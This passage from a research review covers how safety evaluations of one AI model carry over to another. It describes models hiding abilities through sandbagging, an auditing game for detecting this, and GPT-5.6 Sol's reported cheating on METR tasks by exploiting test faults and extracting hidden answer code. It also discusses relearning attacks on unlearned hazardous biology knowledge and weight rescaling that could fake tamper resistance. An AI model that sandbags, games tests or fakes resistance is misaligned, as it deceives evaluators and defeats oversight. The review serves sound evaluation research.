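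If B had inherited a quirk from A, an auditor using these tools would probably have had a better chance of finding it in A than in B. This is a good reason to ask which model B learned from and to audit that model too. This doesn't mean B can rely on A's certificate, because B could have developed problems that A never had.

### Traces of narrow training

Much of the optimism about white-box tools comes from tests on narrow fine-tunes. Szablewski and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. Steering a model with its average activation difference often revealed what the training was about, even when the text used to measure that difference was unrelated to the training.

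A plausible explanation is that narrow training doesn't teach a model when not to bring up a subject. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do better on all of them by shifting its activations towards cakes on every input. No example penalises this shift, so it remains when the model later writes about the weather. Let h₁(x) and h₀(x) be the activations of the trained and clean models on a text x. If training had changed only the model's response to cake questions, the average of h₁(x) − h₀(x) over many unrelated texts would be close to zero. After narrow training, this average can instead point towards cakes, and all four tools use this.

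Integrated DPO fits this explanation. More than 97% of its data was about other things, so a constant shift towards the quirk would have made the model worse at most of its training. The results for data mixing fit less well. Minder and colleagues found that the traces became weaker with as little as one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues added one unrelated example for each one about the quirk, but across eight comparisons on OLMo, the oracle's score fell substantially in only two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

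The reason for this disagreement is unclear. About 36% of the examples in the dataset mixed with transcripts and DPO pairs were duplicates, which the researchers noticed only after the experiments, so the unrelated data may have been less varied than intended. Besides having a different proportion of unrelated data, integrated DPO happens at an earlier stage than mixed post-hoc training and uses far more examples.

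Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured the traces directly in 19 of the OLMo models. They averaged each model's activation differences over 10,000 passages of web text and decoded the result into words. For the two cake models trained on documents, 22.5% and 25.2% of the words were related to the quirk, including "Cooking", "Ingredient" and "recipe". For the other five cake models, the share was at most 0.13%. The 25.2% came from the model with mixed data, so mixing did not reduce the traces there either. Narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces but doesn't always, so an auditor who relies on finding them could be misled by a model that has none.

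### What equal rates leave out

Szablewski and colleagues warn that matching models on trigger prompts does not make them behave alike everywhere. Small differences remained in how often the quirks appeared on unrelated prompts and in how easily another model could guess them. Models with the same rate could differ even on the trigger subject. The cake quirk consists of eight false claims, so two models with a rate of 30% could make different ones. The researchers did not train the same quirk at several strengths, so they could not measure how much readability depends on strength.

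Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check much more than the planted behaviour before they use a model organism to test audit tools. They compare each model organism with its original model on general knowledge, conversation quality, how natural its written reasoning looks, and whether the behaviour can be detected from its activations. To test how natural the reasoning looks, they ask a language model to tell the two models' reasoning apart. If the reasoning is equally natural, the language model should be right only half the time.

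The Lottery models differed considerably on these measures. On a conversation test where the original OLMo scored 5.34, the integrated cake model scored 5.59 and the cake model trained on mixed transcripts scored 3.85. Wang and colleagues show two cake models that cannot be distinguished by expression rate because they displayed the quirk equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally.

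They then tested whether these measures predicted what the audit tools could recover. Without a clean model to subtract, the logit lens recovered more from models that more closely resembled the original. Within each quirk, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with conversation quality and 0.58 with the naturalness of the reasoning.

The direction of this result is surprising, but its generality is limited. Wang and colleagues tested 16 correlations, and only these three remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Activation oracles showed no significant link with any of the measures. The correlations may also reflect the training method more than the model's condition. DPO models usually kept more of their general ability than models trained on transcripts or documents, and they were easier to read with this version of the lens.

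Such a correlation can mislead, as the researchers found when they examined 80 models from another suite, Pando, which follow hidden yes-or-no rules. More capable models seemed easier to audit because simple rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to learn. The same pattern appeared for an auditor that saw only ten of a model's decisions and never interacted with it, so the model's general ability could not have helped. After the researchers controlled for the simplicity of the rule, none of the correlations remained significant.

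The third set of models consisted of versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted medical biases, which linked a patient's gender, age or race to a particular diagnosis or treatment. For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). A model's general condition therefore seems related to what an audit finds, but an auditor can't use it as a simple correction.

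The same study shows that two models can easily match on one behaviour and differ in other ways. The researchers blended the weights of a biased model with those of its original, using (1 − q) parts of the original and q parts of the biased model. At q = 0.8, a model with the age bias showed it about as often as the unblended biased model (q = 1), but its medical accuracy and reasoning were closer to the original's. When q fell below a certain point, the bias weakened too.

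Effects on unrelated beliefs can also depend on the method. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used synthetic documents to plant four AuditBench behaviours in two ways. One was to train the finished model directly on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, was to train an earlier checkpoint, from before the model learned to act as an assistant, and add the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

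Direct training made models worse at telling fact from fiction. A directly trained Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% for the grafted version and 3% for the original model. Before concealment training, the two methods were not well matched on behaviour. On Llama 3.3 70B, grafted models scored 42.5 out of 100 for showing the planted behaviour and directly trained ones scored 74.6. After the researchers trained both kinds of model to conceal the behaviour, the average gap was only about 2 points, but the directly trained models still gave made-up entities a 10 to 35 point higher chance of being real.

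Models that behave the same now may also respond differently to later training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), further training on harmless data sometimes erased a planted behaviour without reducing the model's general ability. The behaviour lasted better if the original training had included answers written by the model itself, or if the model had first learned about the behaviour from documents. This evidence is only suggestive, because the behaviour was not equally strong in all the models to begin with. But it gives auditors a reason to repeat a comparison after an update, even if both models receive the same update.

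### Equal accuracy, different representations

A much simpler experiment shows that a network can retain effects of its training history that are no longer visible in its performance. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset. The study is a single-author preprint on a toy task, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the effect, but its design is unusually clean.

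Each pair of networks started with identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then received the same final training on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matched if the networks' accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other and both were at least 97%. Within 10,000 training updates, 16 of the 20 pairs met this standard.

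To compare the networks' internal representations, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar. Mutlu averaged CKA over two layers and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153). The study has no pairs that shared a history but saw the final data in different random orders, so it is hard to tell how much of this score comes from history.

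The matched networks also disagreed on about 3.1% of their predictions, which is a lot for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates, the average accuracies across all 20 pairs were 98.6% and 98.5%. If the two networks in a pair never made a mistake on the same image, exactly one of them would be wrong on about 2.9% of images, and the measured disagreement was 2.7%. Assuming both figures come from the same images, the networks were making almost entirely different mistakes, so they differed in behaviour as well as in representations despite their equal accuracy.

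More shared training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, the final internal score averaged 0.190, while the accuracies differed by only 0.18 points. The effect also appeared when both early stages used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated, so it does not depend on learning the digits in separate groups.

Mutlu then tested whether the differently arranged representations held the same information. He froze the networks and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the digit from each network's activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the probes' accuracies differed by 0.09 points on average. The 90% interval of −0.04 to 0.22 was well inside the margin of ±0.5 points, so the networks were equivalent by this test.

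With only 50 examples per digit, the probes did 0.58 points better on the networks that had learned the low digits first. Both training histories left the information in the network, but learning the low digits first made it easier to extract from a small sample. Auditors looking for a hidden behaviour are usually closer to this small-sample case, because they have few or no confirmed examples of it.

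## Hidden abilities and the methods that draw them out

If model A answers only 30% of an evaluator's virology questions correctly, it may still know a lot of virology, because the score only measures A's performance with one prompt, one set of tools and one scoring rule. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. If nobody on the evaluation team knows a prompt that works, the ability is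 hidden from them.

A model's ability is the highest score it can reach under any reasonable elicitation procedure, but an evaluator sees only the highest score from the few procedures they tried. A low score is therefore a lower bound on ability. If models A and B both score 30% under the same procedure, their true maxima could be 35% and 80%. An evaluator who extends A's low score to B is assuming that the procedure comes about equally close to the maximum for both.

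### The same ability hidden in two ways

Researchers can test this assumption on models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden. A password-locked model is trained to answer well if the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. It simulates sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test despite having the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also hid abilities by circuit breaking, a kind of retraining that pushes a model's activations away from their original values on chosen inputs. Without the password, both kinds of model do badly on an ordinary test.

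In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several elicitation methods on both kinds of model. Hofstätter's team had made these models from two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy after elicitation, in per cent.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
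| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the start of the answer (prefilling) | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

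The two base models reached similar best scores, 57.8% and 60.8%, but by different methods. An evaluator who used only solved examples would have concluded that the circuit-broken model was much less able, while one who fine-tuned all the weights would have concluded that the password-locked model was. Fine-tuning all the weights was unreliable on the password-locked model, however, with a spread of 17 points across five runs.

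The last row shows the researchers' own method. They looked for attention heads (small components that move information between words) whose coordination with related heads weakened when a model underperformed, then trained adjustments to those heads alone. This gave the most even results, but reached only 39.2% on the circuit-broken instruct model. Without that model's score when given the password, we can't tell whether circuit breaking destroyed some of its ability or whether the ability remained and none of the methods drew it out.

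How well a method recovers a hidden ability also depends on the starting model. Niyigaba and colleagues also told ordinary models to underperform and then tried to recover the ability. Five solved examples raised the MMLU accuracy of Qwen3-32B by about 46 points but lowered that of Mistral-24B by about 9.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, offer an explanation for some of these differences. They made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform in four ways: by instruction, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. They then replaced one value in the model's activations, at a single layer, with the value it has when the model answers honestly. They measured recovery as

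R = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy),

so a model that scores 30% when locked, 80% when honest and 78% after the edit has R = 0.96.

The edit recovered at least 70% of the missing accuracy in 28 of the 33 runs that didn't use circuit breaking, with a median of 96%. It succeeded in none of the 15 circuit-broken runs, where median recovery was about 1% or 5%, depending on the model. According to the researchers, the early layers usually encode the decision to underperform along one direction in the activations, and a later layer uses it to choose the answer. An edit between those two points restores the honest answer. Circuit breaking changes the activations across many layers, which leaves no single value to replace. Tan and colleagues also report that Hofstätter's team found activation steering, a related technique, largely ineffective on circuit-broken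 models.

A second method worked on both the fine-tuned and the circuit-broken models. It stores what the attention layers computed from the password and feeds this back in while the model answers a question without the password. This fully recovered the hidden ability, but that was almost guaranteed, since the model then performs the same computation as if the password were in the prompt. A wrong password in the same format worked about as well. An auditor would still need to know roughly what the password looked like, and the single-layer edit also requires examples of the model answering honestly. Both methods are therefore better for explaining a known lock than for finding an unknown one.

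### An auditing game for sandbagging

Real evaluators don't know whether a model is hiding anything. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations recreated this uncertainty in an auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included reasoning, coding, hard science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with a smaller one it knew to be harmless, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

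In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. The percentages are the blue team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
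| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the trusted reference model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified only one of the five models correctly in phase one, and only two in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The confidence figures were probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded firm answers, but the ranking was also wrong.

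Yew is the most instructive case for anyone comparing two models. The red team made it by taking the trusted reference model and adding layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The blue team expected a larger model to perform better, so it became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Because it was wrong about how Yew was built, the blue team mistakenly concluded, with 95% confidence, that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew behaved like the trusted model.

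Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because Cedar imitated the mistakes of a real weaker model. Prompting did little better, since many prompts improved the harmless models at least as much. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 points, which helped the team suspect the right task. But the same kind of evidence also led to most of the false alarms.

Linear probes trained to recognise deception clearly signalled it in Cedar. They didn't work on Oak, and double negatives triggered them in Baobab. The team trusted the probes so little that it mostly ignored the correct warning about Cedar.

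Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer per task exposed its sandbagging, raising its scores most on the tasks where it had sandbagged most. The team did not have time to try this on the hacking challenges, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Training on other tasks had no such effect on Oak, because it was hiding only one ability.

Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from its one example.

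After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, a method that had roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to underperform. On Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise averaged only 1.09 times the original on tasks where they were sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. An evaluator who had validated the method on instructed models would have expected a much larger gain. Training models to comply with harmful requests didn't help either, although it had worked in *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the test.

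In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. The two games together involved ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The results do show that success at catching one kind of sandbagger is poor evidence of success at catching another.

### Models that are not hiding anything

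An ordinary commercial model's score can also depend heavily on the test procedure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The score depends partly on how few moves the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

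The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The choice of harness affected scores far more than the level of reasoning effort did. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off.

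Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two extra features. Without them, the harness discarded Sol's earlier reasoning, so Sol had to work out each game again after every move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

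The size of the effect varies between models, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed factor. Sol's score nearly tripled and Astra's rose by about 60%, although these results come from different sets of games and Astra had much less room to improve. Reporting a score without naming the harness can mislead people even more. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

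ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and now reports both results. Equal conditions are useful for ranking models but can be unfair in a safety comparison. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and the Standard harness removes it. A model trained without that feature might lose little, so the same harness could bring out nearly all of its ability but only part of an OpenAI model's. To support a claim that neither model can do something dangerous, evaluators should test each with the harness that suits it best.

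Scoring rules can matter as much as harnesses. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

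| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measure of Sol's abilities. It based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress.

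An attempt to cheat is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the task honestly. If METR counts it as a failure, the time horizon estimate combines what Sol can do with what it tends to do. A retrained version of Sol that cheated less could therefore get a longer time horizon without being more capable. METR also believes that the harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts depends partly on the procedure.

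### Would fine-tuning settle the matter?

An evaluator might try to avoid all this by fine-tuning every model on good examples of the task before testing it, without needing to know whether or how the model was hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term way to remove sandbagging. In their tests, a single example was enough to bring out the full ability of both Cedar and Oak on each task where they were sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that one example often recovered most of a locked model's ability on tasks with long answers.

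The number of examples a model needs depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns much less from a single letter than from a full solution. This may be why fine-tuning did so badly on the password-locked Mistral models. It doesn't explain why the same training worked much better on one of the circuit-broken models, so the way a model was made seems to affect how well even fine-tuning works.

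The examples also have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers that were often wrong, or that the models couldn't imitate well, performance stayed below the full ability however many examples they used. This is a serious problem for the abilities that evaluators worry about most, because nobody can write good example answers for a task that no human expert can do. Reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise a good answer, but it can also fail if the model almost never produces one to reward. Taylor and colleagues warn that even good examples could disrupt the way a reasoning model has learned to think if a different model wrote them.

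Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 13 points with the password but by about 35 after training on one example, so a large part of the gain can't have been ability that Oak was hiding. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, and picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the improvement.

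When a test is meant to show that a model cannot do something, overestimating the model's ability is the safer error. Failure after good fine-tuning is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after prompting. If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, the evaluator may not know whether the training revealed the ability or created it. That hardly matters for a model with public weights, because an attacker can train it in the same way. For a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, mistaking a created ability for a hidden one could lead to safeguards that the model doesn't need.

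Any serious claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should include evidence from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can fail to draw out an ability, and its results depend on the examples and settings used. Researchers have also mostly tested it on password-locked models, which may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

### What to record and when to test again

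The European Code already calls for a serious effort at elicitation, but other evaluators can reuse a result only if they know what that effort involved. The record should include the exact configuration, which any certificate needs, and whether the model's refusals were active. It should also describe the harness in enough detail to rebuild it, including the reasoning effort, the time and token limits, and what information the model could retain between steps. If the evaluator fine-tuned the model, the record should include the training examples and how the evaluator decided when to stop.

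Evaluators should also report the scoring rule and the score under any other defensible rule. METR's three estimates are a good model. Evaluators should list the methods that failed too, since a result of 30% after eight different attempts is much stronger evidence than the same result after one.

The evaluation would benefit from a positive control, which tests whether the procedure can find an ability known to exist. The evaluator could hide a harmless ability in copies of the reference model and the candidate, then check whether the procedure recovers it in each. If it recovers 95% of the ability in the reference model and 20% in the candidate, a low score on the candidate is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. A positive control covers only the ways of hiding an ability that someone thought to try, but it directly tests the assumption behind transferring the certification, that the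 procedure works as well on the candidate as on the reference model.

Fresh elicitation is most important when the candidate's training could have changed how easily testers can draw out an ability. Safety training, circuit breaking and attempts to remove knowledge can all have this effect, as can a change in how the model uses its earlier reasoning. A new tool or harness is also a reason for fresh elicitation, even if the weights are the same.

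Distillation needs particular care because the student may already have abilities its teacher lacks. Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams both made locked models by training a strong model to imitate a weaker one whenever the password was absent. A developer could do something similar by accident. If model B began as a more capable model than A and then learned to copy A's answers, B might score as badly as A on virology while still knowing much more. Matching scores would be more reassuring if B had started from random weights and learned only from A, since it would have had no other source of virology knowledge.

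METR has extended a finding from one model to another without starting again. It first judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks. It then concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an improvement, with no changes critical to those risks in its architecture, training incentives or affordances. It also measured the new model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes. The same standard would be harder for B to meet, because B has a different architecture and learned to imitate A instead of going through A's training.

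## Dangerous knowledge filtered out or unlearned

Suppose three models all score about 25% on a four-option test of hazardous biology, which is what guessing would achieve. The first model's developer removed the relevant documents before pre-training. The second developer trained an ordinary model and then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. The third distilled that unlearned model into a student with random starting weights. All three models could be certified as unable to answer these questions, but someone with access to the weights might be able to get one model to answer them correctly much faster than another.

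### How a relearning test works

In a relearning test, an evaluator briefly fine-tunes a model on the removed subject and retests it at intervals. If the score jumps after a few steps, the model probably still had the knowledge and the fine-tuning only made it usable again. The main result is how quickly the score rises, not the highest score it reaches.

Biology papers will teach some biology to any model, so the evaluator needs a model that never learned the subject for comparison. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, measure robustness as

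(P_candidate − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where each P is a model's performance on the removed subject after the same relearning. If an unlearned model climbs to 60%, a filtered model to 30% and the candidate to 36%, the candidate's robustness is 0.8. A score of 0 means that it is as fragile as the unlearned model, and 1 means that it is as resistant as the filtered one.

Whether an attack recovers unlearned knowledge can depend on the training material and the learning rate. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), relearning is effective because of access to the forgotten examples, and indirect substitutes recover far less. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The attack succeeded against every method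 when the attacker could choose from enough learning rates.

A model can also appear to resist relearning because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A version unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the model's activations on unwanted material towards a random direction, regained about 27 percentage points. Some other versions regained little because unlearning had ruined their general ability. Evaluators should therefore measure general ability alongside relearning.

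### Copying a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues tested whether unlearned models relearn quickly only because unlearning is imprecise, and whether a model that behaved exactly as if it had never learned the subject would be safe. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model is what perfect filtering would produce if Korean were the dangerous subject.

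They then trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The training minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)],

where q(v) is the probability that the English-only model gives to v as the next token, p(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero only if the two models agree on the probability of every token, which is a much stricter comparison than one between test scores. The loss approached zero, and Lee and colleagues describe the agreement as effectively perfect. They did not set an equivalence margin, and the match applies to the kinds of text they trained on.

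Next, the researchers fine-tuned both students and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the English-only model. The pattern held at every learning rate and in a second experiment, in which 300-million-parameter models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

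The two students had the same architecture, teacher and distillation data, and nearly the same outputs. The difference in relearning came from their starting weights. This difference is a second reason, besides possible hidden abilities, to ask what model B was before it learned to copy A.

A little calculus explains how this can happen. If an attacker takes one small training step on an example z, with learning rate η, the model's output on another input x changes by approximately

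Δf(x) ≈ −η J(x) J(z)ᵀ g.

Here J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and g is the slope of the training loss with respect to the output on z. Two models with identical outputs have the same g but can have different J. Ordinary tests measure only the outputs f, so they can miss a difference in how fast the models learn.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who wants to remove knowledge usually has no perfectly filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers they had put through three standard unlearning methods. One of these, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers on the unwanted subject. With MaxEnt, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 88% to 80%.

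The unlearned models quickly relearned the unwanted abilities. Students distilled from them into random weights relearned much more slowly, and some were nearly as resistant as a filtered model. A student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire abilities that the teacher has but never shows. The student's resistance also depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, RMU had removed less of the unwanted ability than the other methods and done more damage to the abilities meant to be kept, and its student was less resistant than the others.

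Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper method called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the original weights to replace. A higher α made the models more resistant but also more expensive to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. A model card that says only "distilled" therefore leaves out an important detail, because the student may have kept most of its old weights or none of them.

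The results were weaker on a more realistic model, Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and the overall trade-off was no better than with other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training. So the best evidence for unlearning by distillation comes from very small models.

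### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a larger scale, training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped any document containing at least two of 6,178 blocked terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

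The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. In the separate-answer format, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% in both biology columns.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | General benchmarks, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

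The filtered models performed at about chance when each answer was scored separately, but well above chance on multiple choice. Test-taking tricks may explain some of that difference. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question, but the remaining questions probably still contain some clues.

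They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, the retraining method described in the previous section. Before this fine-tuning, circuit-broken and filtered models had similarly low biology scores. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text instead of biology papers soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

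The attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Other work finds a smaller advantage for filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore medical knowledge to models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU. Filtering individual tokens instead raised that ratio to 13. *DETER* (2026) notes that a model can still learn about a subject from whatever the filter leaves in. Suppressing the knowledge during pre-training more than doubled resistance compared with filtering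 alone.

### A challenge to the filtering result

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that much of the apparent resistance in *Deep Ignorance* may depend on how the weights are scaled. A language model's attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves the model's answers unchanged but changes how fast it learns.

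For a query weight q and a key weight k with product s = qk, a small step of gradient descent changes s by about −ηg(q² + k²), where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to s. If q and k are both 1, q² + k² is 2. If q is 8 and k is 1/8, the product is still 1, but q² + k² is about 64, so s changes about 32 times as fast. Two models can therefore answer every prompt identically and still differ greatly in their resistance to fine-tuning.

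A filtered model rescaled by a factor of 8 reached 69.3% accuracy on the attacker's training data within 293 updates, compared with 68.9% for an unfiltered model that was not rescaled. Rescaling in the other direction could make an unfiltered model look as resistant as a filtered one, so a developer could use it to pass a relearning test with fixed settings.

This is a serious objection to treating slow relearning as proof of safety, but it doesn't make filtering useless. Accuracy on the training data shows that a model has absorbed the attacker's material, not that it knows facts the material left out. An attacker would still have to find the data. The safest conclusion is that an evaluator should report the fastest attack found after trying different scalings and learning rates.

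### What filtering did not prevent

Filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested models with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Circuit-broken models often failed to use the passage, so combining the two safeguards protected against more kinds of attack. No model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

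Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. A model needs specific facts to answer a question about a virus, and those facts may appear in only a few documents, but it can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any such facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

### Can resistance move to another model?

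The evidence so far suggests that resistance depends on how a model was made. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Native Safety Travel?* whether a model that had learned safe behaviour in pre-training could pass its resistance on to an ordinary model. Their teacher model was the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles before training it.

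Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and, at each token, moves its probabilities for what should come next towards the teacher's. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from responses that the teacher wrote. Because the on-policy student learns from its own responses instead, it gets corrections for mistakes that the teacher would never have made.

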